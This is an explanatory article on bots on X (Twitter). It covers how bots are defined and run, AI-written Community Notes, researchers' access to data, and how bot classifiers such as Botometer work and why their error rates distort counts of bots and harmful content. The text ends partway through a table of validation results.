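# Bots on X (Twitter): how many there are and how much harmful content they put in front of people

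## What counts as a bot, and what can be counted

A bot on X, formerly Twitter, is an account where software produces all or most of the posts or other actions. Some bots post earthquake alerts or football scores. Others advertise frauds or flood a topic with copies of one message. Researchers have studied bots for more than a decade, and in 2022 the subject became a public quarrel when Elon Musk, then trying to get out of buying the company, disputed its statement that fewer than 5% of accounts were fake or spam. The quarrel was about prevalence, the true share of bots in a stated population of accounts. Prevalence alone is a poor guide to how much harmful material people see, which also depends on how much bots post, how many people see the posts, and what is in them.

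### How software runs an account

The official way to automate an account is through X's application programming interface (API), which lets programs read from and post to the platform without opening the website. A developer registers an app, the owner of an account authorises it, and the program can then publish, repost or reply by sending requests to X's servers. A weather bot, for example, fetches a forecast every hour, puts the numbers into a template and posts the result. X's *Automation rules* (2026) allow programs to post for information, entertainment or novelty, but not to like posts or reply to strangers because they used a certain keyword. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require developers to switch on an "Automated" label, name the operator in the account's bio and link the bot to an account that a person manages. In February 2026 X restricted automated replies on most of its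 API plans, but not automated main posts, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

The unofficial route is a script that clicks and types on the website as a person would. X bans this, and accounts that do it risk permanent suspension. PiunikaWeb reported that in February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that accounts without a human tapping on the screen risked suspension, and told developers to hold off connecting bots except through the official API. Someone who wants a bot to pass for a person has a reason to take the risk, because bots that follow the API rules must be labelled. A count of labelled accounts would therefore miss many of the bots people worry about.

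A language model replaces the template as the source of a bot's words, which still have to reach X through the API, a script or a person posting by hand. The main change is in cost. Tuğrulcan Elmas, a researcher at Indiana University and Edinburgh, observes that language models have cut the cost of a bot that sounds convincingly human to almost nothing, while X's sharing of advertising revenue pays accounts for attracting engagement (Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*). X requires written approval for any bot that replies with AI-generated text. Many operators evidently don't ask for it, since in July 2026 the company spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*).

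### Where the borders run

*What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng, 2025) points out that there is no universal definition of a bot, and the definitions differ enough to change a count. The Indiana University group behind Botometer, a widely used bot-detection tool, calls an account a bot if software controls it at least partly (Magdalene, *How Many Bots are on Twitter?*, 2022). This includes cyborgs, which a person and software run together. Botometer let users label accounts they looked up, and Elmas reports 5,710 such labels: 1,285 bot, 897 cyborg and 3,528 human. Bots make up 23% of the labels if cyborgs don't count as bots and 38% if they do, a gap that comes only from the definition. Neither figure estimates prevalence, because people mostly looked up accounts they already found suspicious.

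The border between bot and cyborg is hard to place when software writes the posts but a person can veto them. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, built a program that watches for requests to fact-check posts about American elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections with several language models (DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). She calls it a bot, but strictly it is a cyborg, because she approves each draft before it goes out. If she stopped checking, it would become a bot, and outsiders would see no difference. The border between cyborg and ordinary human user is also hard to place when people "donate" their login to an organisation that posts on their behalf. Such an account can carry its owner's own remarks and a campaign's automatic messages on the same day.

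A social bot is a bot that passes for a human user. The earthquake account is clearly not one, but for other accounts the answer depends on who is looking and how closely. For example, an account might have a human name and portrait but say in the last line of its bio that software runs it. A reader who sees one of its replies in a long thread may take it for a person unless they open the profile.

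Troll accounts differ from bots because a person runs them, provoking or deceiving on purpose, often behind an invented identity. An account is inauthentic if it misrepresents who is behind it or why, and it need not involve software. One example is an account run by a paid employee who poses as a voter in another country. If the employee has a chatbot write every reply and pastes the replies in by hand, "cyborg" is again the least bad word for the account. A detector that examines posting times will find office hours and lunch breaks, but one that examines the prose may flag the account as automated.

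Coordinated accounts are those whose posts, reposts or timing are too alike to be independent. The Indiana group, writing in Magdalene, stresses that each of them can look normal when examined alone. Real people also coordinate, which makes the category hard to define. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy, users may organise in support of a cause, but one operator may not use several accounts to boost the same content. If a campaign asks a thousand volunteers to paste one sentence at noon, software that looks for matching text and timing will flag all thousand, though each is a separate person with an opinion. Coordinated bots can also be harmless. X's own example of permitted automation is a set of accounts, run by one operator, that post nearly identical announcements when the Hubble telescope passes over different cities.

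### Automation and harm are separate properties

Bots need not do harm, and the clearest evidence is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Volunteers propose short corrections to other people's posts and rate one another's proposals. X shows a note to the public only after raters who normally disagree have found it helpful. X opened note-writing to software in July 2025, and the first AI writer joined that September. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to a count by Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

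The largest of these writers is thoroughly automated. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers, describes the program, called the Community Writer. It fetches posts that users have asked about or questioned and picks those likely to earn a visible note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, draft candidate notes, and other models filter out the weak ones. After submitting notes, the program checks their ratings every 60 seconds and deletes those that seem likely to fail. People only request notes and rate them.

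Two studies disagree on whether AI-written Community Notes are more likely than human ones to be rated helpful and so shown to the public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that raters found 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes helpful between September 2025 and March 2026. In a field test of a single AI writer, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the reverse, with 13.07% for AI notes and 18.02% for human ones. They point out that AI writers submit later and so collect fewer ratings. Most notes of either kind never get enough ratings for a verdict, but among those that do, AI notes were rated helpful more often in both studies: 88.8% against 68.5% in R Street's, and about 92% against 81% when calculated from Li and Bakker's figures. Nothing in these results resembles the spam or propaganda that people associate with the word "bot",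 though the ratings are volunteers' opinions rather than checks for accuracy, and an AI writer can be wrong.

People can openly declare a bot without saying who owns it. In May Mantzarlis thought hobbyists and researchers were behind the AI writers. By October it was clear that X itself ran the dominant ones, six Community Writer accounts. They had written 55% of all notes rated helpful in September, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. X marks AI-written notes on the rating form, so raters could tell that an AI had written them, but outsiders had not known whose AI it was. X also has a cyborg system, Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, in which Grok writes a draft and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this process.

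Accounts that aren't automated also spread harmful content. The Indiana group found that verified, high-profile accounts openly spread COVID-19 misinformation on both Twitter and Facebook.

Negative content also differs from harmful content. Content is negative if people or sentiment software judge its wording to be hostile, fearful or sad. It is harmful if it belongs to a category held to do damage, such as hate speech, scams, falsehoods or illegal material. An accurate report that police beat a protester is negative, but the public benefits from seeing it. A cheerful post that falsely promises to double any bitcoin sent to an address is harmful, but sentiment software will probably score it as happy. So a finding that bots post more negative messages than humans do does not show whether they post more harmful ones.

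### Four shares that are easy to confuse

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots. Each bot posts 20 times a day and each human once. A bot's post gets 2 views and a human's post gets 100. A view (or impression) is one display of a post to a human user. Ten percent of the bots' posts are harmful, compared with 1% of the humans' posts. Harmful posts get as many views as other posts by the same kind of account. All these numbers are invented.

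| Per day | Bots | Humans | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Posts | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 950 × 1 = 950 | 51% |
| Views | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 950 × 100 = 95,000 | 2% |
| Harmful views | 2,000 × 10% = 200 | 95,000 × 1% = 950 | 17% |

"Bots are 5% of the platform", "bots write half of everything" and "bots are 2% of what people see" are all true here. The bot share of harmful views is higher than the bot share of all views because a bot's post is ten times as likely to be harmful. In general, if bots receive a share *v* of views, and *b* and *h* are the harmful fractions of bot and human posts, then the bot share of harmful views is

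*vb* / (*vb* + (1 − *v*)*h*).

Removing every bot from this platform would cut harmful views from 1,150 a day to 950, a drop of about 17%. A study that counted harmful posts and ignored views would make the bot problem look much worse, because bots write 100 of the roughly 110 harmful posts, or 91%.

The bots' share of harmful views depends heavily on how many views each of their posts gets. If each bot post drew 20 views instead of 2, bots would still be 5% of accounts and 51% of posts, but their share of harmful views would rise from 17% to 68%. It is therefore important to measure exposure, meaning the display of a post to a human user. Many studies have to settle for engagement (likes, reposts and replies), which is a poorer measure because bots can like and repost one another without any person seeing the result.

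Community Notes shows the same divergence. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026 the Community Writer accounted for 41% of proposed notes, 52% of notes shown to the public and 55% of views of those notes. Its share is higher among shown notes than proposed ones because a larger fraction of its notes win approval. The engineers argue that its share of views is higher still because it works quickly and its notes go up sooner. Only 19 AI-writer accounts of any kind were active, a negligible share of the accounts on X.

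Platform-wide averages also don't show which users encounter bots. The Indiana group found more automated activity in discussions of cryptocurrency than in discussions of cats. It concluded that whether overall prevalence is 5% or 20% makes little difference to an individual user, whose experience depends on whom they follow and what they read about.

### What data researchers could get

Outside researchers have never had access to company data such as the IP addresses and phone numbers that can tie many accounts to one operator. But they could once collect public posts cheaply, because Twitter gave academics a free research API and offered a public stream of about 1% of new posts, which the Internet Archive saved. Elmas used 3.2 billion posts from that archive, covering September 2020 to January 2023.

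A sample of posts is a poor sample of accounts because accounts that post often are more likely to appear in it, as Elmas acknowledges. On the invented platform, a random 1% of one day's posts would include about 9 of the 50 bots and between 9 and 10 of the 950 humans. Nearly half the accounts in the sample would be bots, although bots are only 5% of the accounts on the platform.

Twitter withdrew the free research API in 2023 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). As a result, public checks on Botometer fell from roughly 520 a day in June 2023 to none by early July. Most people were left with a commercial service, whose "Pro" tier cost $5,000 a month. X's *Restricted Use Cases* still allows academics to share unlimited lists of post IDs for non-commercial research, but recipients need working access to turn an ID back into a post. X's developer guidelines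 also prohibit using its data to train any machine-learning model except Grok. Read literally, this would cover a bot classifier, but Miller and colleagues describe a narrower ban on training foundation or frontier models.

Researchers can also seek data from X under European law. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, in effect since 2023, requires the largest platforms to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public on the site. Article 40(4), fully in force since October 2025, lets researchers who meet stricter conditions apply through national regulators for non-public data. X was slow to comply with Article 40(12). It had no defined process for assessing applications for the first five months and approved none, and its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%, according to the European Commission decision analysed in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access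 Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failings on researchers' access. X is contesting the fine in court with the US government's support, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

Researchers have also sued X for data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, API access without quotas until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). The group wanted to study risks around Hungary's April election, including bot networks, according to its lawyers (Hausfeld, *Data access under the DSA*). The order covered both the reach of posts and engagement with them (Reuters, *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). Researchers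 need data on reach to measure exposure.

Researchers may get wider access to X's data. In July 2026 X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to remove the contract terms that forbid them to scrape it (collect it from the site with a program). It has until January 2027 to do so and must then submit an independent audit (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). The board of national regulators that advised the Commission considered the plan insufficient.

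Even generous data access can omit posts that users saw. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) recorded the posts Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research APIs. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of them. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% became unavailable within weeks, often because the platform had removed them for breaking its rules. If X's new access works the same way, a researcher who collects data a month late will find fewer bots than users encountered.

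## How bot classifiers work and how their errors distort a count

Outsiders who want to count bots usually run a list of accounts through a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell bots from humans. Most have used Botometer. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022), a sharp critique of research built on the tool, reports that a Google Scholar search for it in May 2022 returned 1,720 results. A classifier can be right about nine accounts in ten and still give a count of bots that is nearly three times too high, partly because of how the program works and partly because of arithmetic.

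### From labelled accounts to a bot score

Botometer's first examples of bots came from a honeypot. In 2011 researchers set up accounts that posted meaningless messages, expecting only other bots to follow them, and collected the followers. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, trained the classifier on about 15,000 of these followers and 16,000 verified human accounts. They then had four volunteers label 3,000 more profiles as human, bot or undecided. The volunteers saw sample accounts of both kinds but got no precise instructions, and they spent about 35 seconds on each profile. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

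By 2019 the training collection had grown to 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans (Yang, Varol and colleagues, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, 2019). The honeypot accounts were still the largest group of bots. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the original honeypot study called these accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. If many of them were human spammers, Botometer learned to recognise spam as well as automation.

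For each account, Botometer fetched up to 200 recent tweets and 100 tweets mentioning it, and turned them into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some described the account's profile, such as its age, its follower count and the number of digits in its name. Others described the accounts it interacted with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, the gaps between its posts, its grammar and vocabulary, and its sentiment. Many features summarised the same measurement in different ways. The gap between posts, for example, produced eight features, including the minimum, maximum, mean and median. Sentiment features scored how happy, agitated or polarised the wording was, so an account's tone was used as evidence of whether it was a bot.

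The features go into a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the features (does the account post more than 40 times a day? does it have fewer than ten followers?) that ends in "bot" or "human". Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. The bot score is the fraction of trees that end in "bot", so an account gets 0.63 if 63 of 100 do. That does not mean the account has a 63% chance of being a bot, but so many users thought it did that Botometer's makers switched the website to a scale from 0 to 5.

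To count bots, a researcher also has to choose a threshold, the score above which an account is classified as a bot. Varol and colleagues tried different thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy on their labelled accounts. With that threshold, the classifier labelled 89% of the bots as bots (the true positive rate) and 15% of the humans as bots (the false positive rate). They calculated these rates by treating the volunteers' labels as correct. No threshold could have avoided errors, because the scores overlap. Humans clustered around 0.1 and honeypot bots around 0.9, but the newer bots that volunteers had identified clustered around 0.6.

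Later researchers have chosen very different thresholds. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, cites published values from 0.25 to 0.76. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored about 522,000 followers of German political parties in May 2019, they got 67% bots with a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8% with 0.76. The same threshold can also give different results after a software update. After a 2018 update rescaled the scores, *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019) lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to keep the same sensitivity.

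Version 4 of Botometer replaced the single forest with one for humans and one for each type of bot, and used whichever gave the clearest answer. Humans resemble one another more than bots do, and different clues expose different bots. Fake followers, for example, stand out because they follow far more accounts than follow them. A simpler version, BotometerLite, used only the profile and could process 8.6 million accounts a day instead of 43,200, but was somewhat less accurate. Classifiers still do worse on accounts unlike those they learned from. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another. In some pairings the classifier did worse than chance at ranking bots above humans.

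### Complete automation probability

Since 2018 Botometer has also reported a "complete automation probability", or CAP, which is meant to be the chance that an account is a bot. It comes from Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(score | bot) × P(bot) / P(score).

P(score | bot) is how often bots get a given score, and P(score) is how often all accounts do. Botometer's makers estimated both by fitting smooth curves to the scores of the bots and humans in the training data. P(bot), the prior, is the chance that an account is a bot before its score is known. They couldn't estimate it from the training data, because researchers had chosen how many bots and humans to collect, so they set it at 15%.

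The prior makes a large difference. If a score is ten times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 91% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots. With a prior of 15% the chance is 64%, and with 5% it is 34%. The 15% figure was the top of Varol and colleagues' estimate for active English-language accounts, made with an earlier version of Botometer. CAP is a better guide to a single account than the raw score, but it doesn't reliably measure how common bots are. Its average over a whole population falls between the true share and 15%, even if the fitted curves are exactly right.

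### Text, networks and groups

Text-based detectors classify an account mainly by what it writes. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a system that estimates the share of bots in a community, uses language models to convert an account's bio and 20 latest tweets into lists of numbers, which a final layer turns into a bot probability. Operators can evade these detectors by mixing in posts copied from real people or written by a chatbot. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested a content-based classifier and a behaviour-based one on the same 730 accounts. The content-based classifier mislabelled 13.0% of humans and missed 32.2% of bots, while the behaviour-based one mislabelled 3.4% of humans and missed 11.8% of bots. Combining the two reduced these errors to 2.2% and 10.2%.

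Graph-based detectors use an account's connections to judge whether it is a bot. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each account and repeatedly blends in the numbers of its neighbours, the accounts connected to it. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. This helps to find bots that look ordinary but follow one another, though the amount of data needed grows very fast with each round. The detectors can also depend on a clue that stops working. This is a serious problem with the verification badge, which X now sells. Tan and colleagues took communities in which half the accounts were bots and changed only the badges. One graph-based model, BotRGCN, estimated the share of bots at 0.01% when every account had a badge and at 84% when none did.

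Group-based detectors compare accounts with one another and need no labelled examples. DeBot looks for accounts that post in synchrony. Another method writes each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, and searches for long stretches that several accounts share. These methods can find coordinated bots that other detectors miss, but they have to compare pairs of accounts, and a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. They also miss bots that act alone and flag people who coordinate, so the number of accounts they flag is not a count of bots.

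Different detectors often disagree about the same account, and most don't report how uncertain their classifications are. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) presents one that does. Setting aside the accounts with the most uncertain classifications, about 11% of the total, raised accuracy on the rest from 93.9% to 97.2%. That would help a platform decide which accounts to suspend, but it helps less with counting bots, because the accounts set aside still have to be classified as bots or not.

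### The arithmetic of a count

Let *p* be the true share of bots in a population, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The bots that the classifier catches make up *pt* of all accounts, and the humans it mislabels make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The measured share of bots, *q*, is the sum:

*q* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

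Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count", which *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) credits to the computer scientist George Forman.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a classifier catches 80% of bots and mislabels 10% of humans. It flags 400 bots and 950 humans, so the measured share of bots is 13.5%, while the true share is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. Its accuracy is 89.5%, but labeling every account human would score 95%. The table shows the same classifier's results in other populations.

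| True share of bots | Measured share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 15% | 20.5% | 59% |
| 33% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 89% |

This classifier's estimate never falls below 10%, even when there are no bots. It overcounts bots when they make up less than a third of accounts and undercounts them when they make up more. At exactly a third, the two kinds of error cancel out. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect in simulated networks, where errors of 20% in both directions made a group that was 20% of the network look like about 30%.

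The correction recovers the true 5%, since (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.05, but its accuracy depends on the error rates used. Suppose a researcher measures 13.5% and knows only that the false positive rate is between 5% and 13%. The true share could then be anywhere from about 0.7% to 11%. A false positive rate of 14% would give a negative answer, which shows that one of the inputs is wrong. Mistakes about the true positive rate matter much less here. If it were 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the corrected share would be 5.8% or 4.4%. In general, a small error in *f* shifts the answer (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as an equal error in *t*, which is 19 times as much when bots are 5% of accounts.

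Measuring *f* precisely takes many accounts labelled as human. With 500 of them, chance alone leaves a margin of about 3.6 percentage points either way on the corrected 5%. Reducing that to one point takes about 6,400, even if everything else is known exactly. Anyone who can label accounts reliably would do better to draw about 1,800 at random and count the bots by hand, which gives the same one-point margin without a classifier. Classifiers are worth using when someone needs many separate counts, such as one per topic or week, and the error rates stay the same across them.

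Rarer categories are even harder to count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find cases of harm in police crash reports, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is a true case, false positives outnumber true cases unless the classifier is nearly perfect, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The study therefore filters the reports first and applies the correction only to those that remain, about 78% of which are true cases. Counting bots that pose as voters in one election, for example, would probably require the same approach.

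### When error rates don't transfer

Researchers usually take *t* and *f* from the accounts used to test the classifier and rarely measure them in the population they are studying. Berry and colleagues point out that this assumes bots in the test collection have the same mix of features as bots in the population, and likewise for humans. The proportion of bots may differ between the test collection and the population.

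*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes several ways new data can differ from old. If a bot network doubles in size but behaves as before, only the prevalence of bots has changed, and the correction still works. It can fail if the new accounts have different features, as when a researcher applies a classifier trained on English-language accounts to Turkish ones. It can also fail if a feature no longer indicates what it used to. For example, smooth, repetitive prose once suggested that a post came from a template, but it may now come from a person who uses a chatbot to edit their posts.

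Giroux and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on equal numbers of bots and humans. It mislabelled about 7% of the humans in its test set, but about half of another 6,142 humans left over from the same collections. This is surprising because accounts from the same source should be similar, and two other kinds of classifier didn't have this problem. Giroux and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's poorer ability to generalise. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used the 7% figure to correct a bot count for the leftover accounts would have greatly underestimated how many humans had been counted as bots.

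Comparing measured shares is safer than taking any one of them as the true share, as long as *t* and *f* stay the same. A change in the true share then appears as a smaller change in the measured share. With the classifier above, a rise in bots from 5% to 10% would be measured as a rise from 13.5% to 17%. *Brexit and bots* (2021) found an increase in bots around the 2019 UK election, whether the threshold labelled the top 1% or the top 10% of accounts as bots. This rules out a lucky choice of threshold, but the election may have drawn in more of the humans whom the classifier tends to mislabel. That would raise *f*, and with it the measured share at every threshold, even if there were no new bots.

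### Is counting by threshold circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that the usual method assumes its own answer. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible should label an account a bot only if

P(features | bot) / P(features | human) > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left side is how much more typical the account's features are of bots than of humans. The right side depends on the prevalence. If half of accounts are bots, any account whose features are more typical of bots than of humans should count as a bot. If 5% are bots, the features should be at least 19 times as typical of bots as of humans. Choosing a threshold therefore means assuming a prevalence, which is what the researcher set out to measure. Someone who expects many bots will pick a low threshold and find many. They say that keeping the default threshold doesn't help, because it carries over the share of bots in the training data.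 They conclude that classifiers are of little use for estimating prevalence unless bots and humans hardly overlap.

This is a fair criticism of studies that publish the raw count above a threshold, but it overstates the limits of classifiers themselves. Researchers need to know the prevalence to find the threshold with the fewest errors, but they don't need that threshold to correct a count. Suppose the classifier from the table has a stricter setting that catches only 50% of bots and mislabels 2% of humans. In a population with 5% bots, it would flag 4.4% of accounts instead of 13.5%. The raw counts differ by a factor of about three, but the corrected counts agree, because (4.4 − 2) / (50 − 2) is also 0.05. If corrected counts at different thresholds differ by more than chance can explain, the error rates must be wrong for that population.

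Prevalence can even be estimated without a threshold. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes a method that sorts scores into bins and uses labelled cases to show how positives and negatives spread across them. The method then works out which mixtures of the two patterns could have produced the scores in the unlabelled population, giving a range of plausible prevalences that widens when there are few labelled cases. It was tried on problems such as viruses' resistance to antibodies. It still assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases of the same kind get similar scores.

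Avoiding this circularity therefore requires *t* and *f* for the population in question. Studies seldom have them, so Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism still applies. When they checked flagged accounts by hand, nearly all turned out to be human, which suggests that error rates borrowed from another population can be far off. They also point out that people who expect to find many bots are quicker to label an account as one. Varol and colleagues' volunteers agreed poorly with one another, so expectations could easily have influenced their labels and the error rates calculated from them.

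### How BotPercent calibrates

BotPercent tries to calibrate classifier scores before counting bots. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the accounts it rates 70% likely to be bots are in fact bots. Some papers on newer detectors report calibration error. *CSC* (2026) gives three measures of calibration alongside accuracy.

To build BotPercent, Tan and colleagues trained eight models on a merged collection of 1,216,758 accounts. Two models use profile features, two use text and four use the network. The researchers then adjusted each model by temperature scaling, which divides its raw output by a constant, the temperature, before a fixed formula converts the result into a probability. For instance, a raw output of 2 would normally convert to a probability of 88%, but a temperature of 2 reduces it to 1, which converts to 73%. This brings an overconfident model's probabilities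 closer to 50%. The researchers chose the temperature that best fit a set of labelled accounts held back from training. BotPercent then takes a weighted sum of the eight models' probabilities, using weights also learned from labelled accounts, labels each account as a bot or a human, and reports the percentage of bots.

BotPercent still ends by counting yes-or-no labels. Temperature scaling moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it would not change the count for a single model. It matters in BotPercent because it stops an overconfident model from outweighing the others in the sum. In ten test communities where half the accounts were bots, BotPercent overestimated the share of bots by 3.9% with this calibration and by 23.8% without it.

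A half-bot community is an easy test, though, because a classifier's errors can cancel out. BotPercent got 73% of individual accounts right on an expert-labelled set. A classifier that is wrong about 27% of bots and 27% of humans would report exactly 50% bots in a half-bot community, but 29% where bots are 5% of accounts. Tan and colleagues also tried communities with between 10% and 90% bots, and the estimates were close to the true share in each. By the formula above, if error rates stay the same across communities, this is possible only if *t* is near 100% and *f* is near zero. So BotPercent was probably much more accurate on those accounts than on the expert-labelled ones, and it is unclear which of the two an ordinary group of X users resembles more. Tan and colleagues' later estimates for real communities are uncertain for the same reason.

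### When the mislabelled humans are the loudest

Classification errors also distort how bots appear to behave. If a classifier's precision is 30%, then 70% of the accounts it labels as bots are human. If those people post often and angrily about politics, bots will appear to do so too.

In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 accounts are bots. Some invented figures for how often accounts post, and how many of their posts are hostile, illustrate how far the results can go wrong. Each bot posts 20 times a day, and 10% of its posts are hostile. The 950 humans mislabelled as bots each post 40 times a day, and 30% of their posts are hostile. The other 8,550 humans each post twice a day, and 5% of their posts are hostile.

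| | Truth | Study's result |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' share of accounts | 5% | 13.5% |
| Bots' share of posts | 15% | 71% |
| Hostile share of bots' posts | 10% | 27% |
| Hostile share of humans' posts | 22% | 6% |
| Bots' share of hostile posts | 8% | 92% |

Humans actually post more hostile messages than bots do, both in total and as a share of their posts, but the study would find the opposite and attribute nearly all the hostility on the platform to bots. If every post got the same number of views, its estimate of how much hostile material bots put in front of people would be wrong by the same amount. Correcting the number of accounts wouldn't help, because the mislabelled humans are a tenth of all humans but write 69% of human posts.

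Some evidence suggests that real errors lean this way. Varol and colleagues found that Botometer mislabelled some unusually active people, who tended to retweet a lot. Its features include posting rates and sentiment, so busy or emotional posting can affect the score directly. This matters for studies like *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), which claims that a few bots are responsible for a disproportionate share of links to unreliable sources. It used Botometer to score 915 accounts that had shared such links and counted those above 0.5 as bots. The claim may well be right, but if Botometer gives higher scores to people who share a great deal, part of the connection between bots and heavy sharing comes from the tool.

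Mislabelled humans can also make bots look less active than they are. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave very high scores to accounts that had posted only once, and that long-inactive accounts often scored high too. A list of a politician's followers includes many dormant accounts, so the humans mislabelled as bots there may be mostly silent. A sample of people who posted about an election leaves out most of those accounts and is more likely to include the very active partisans.

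Classification errors also distort measurements of who connects with whom. In Berry and colleagues' simulations, misclassifying 20% of accounts made accounts look much less likely to connect with others in their own group, with an average error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A study of who retweets whom could similarly find bots mixing with humans when many of the supposed bots are human.

To correct an estimate of exposure, researchers would need error rates for views instead of accounts, such as the share of all views of humans' posts that goes to humans the classifier mislabels as bots. They could estimate these rates by sampling accounts for hand-checking in proportion to their views.

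## Tests of bot classifiers on accounts that can be checked

To measure how often a classifier is wrong, researchers have to run it on accounts they can identify as human or bot in some other way. They can use members of parliament as known humans and accounts that publish their own source code as known bots, or they can read the profiles of accounts the classifier has flagged. Most of these tests have examined Botometer, which separates bots from humans fairly well in some collections of accounts. But when people checked the accounts it had flagged as bots in several real studies, nearly all were human.

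### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Their examples of humans were 516 German and 502 American national politicians. Their examples of bots were 27 German-language accounts and 928 others, mostly from Botwiki, an online directory of creative bots. The other 2,161 accounts came from a set that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand and that was part of Botometer's training data. Most of these accounts should have been easy to classify. A program requested every account's score at midnight each day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

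Researchers often measure a classifier by the area under its ROC curve, or ROC-AUC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Botometer got 0.85 on the full collection, compared with the 0.94 its makers had reported in 2017.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common bots are, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how badly false positives distort a count when bots are rare. The precision-recall curve does show this, by plotting precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate). The area under the curve (PR-AUC) is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops until the classifier catches every bot. A classifier that assigns scores at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of bots.

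Botometer's PR-AUC was 0.77 when bots made up 40% of the test accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that bots made up 15%, the upper end of Varol and colleagues' estimate for Twitter. The PR-AUC fell to 0.50, while the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.85.

| Accounts tested | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC with 15% bots |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| US politicians and 928 bots | 0.93 | 0.79 |
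| Botometer's own labelled accounts | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| German politicians and the same 928 bots | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and 27 German bots | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The US and German politicians were compared with the same 928 bots, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.77 arose entirely because the German politicians got more bot-like scores. One likely reason is language, which matters for some of Botometer's features. A version of the score designed for English did worse on the German politicians and German bots, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68. But inactivity may matter more. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found that most had hardly used their accounts during the test. Only one showed any automation, because she had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too.

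Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also calculated precision at two thresholds from published studies, a bot score of 0.76 and a complete automation probability (CAP) of 0.25. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Threshold | Accounts | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
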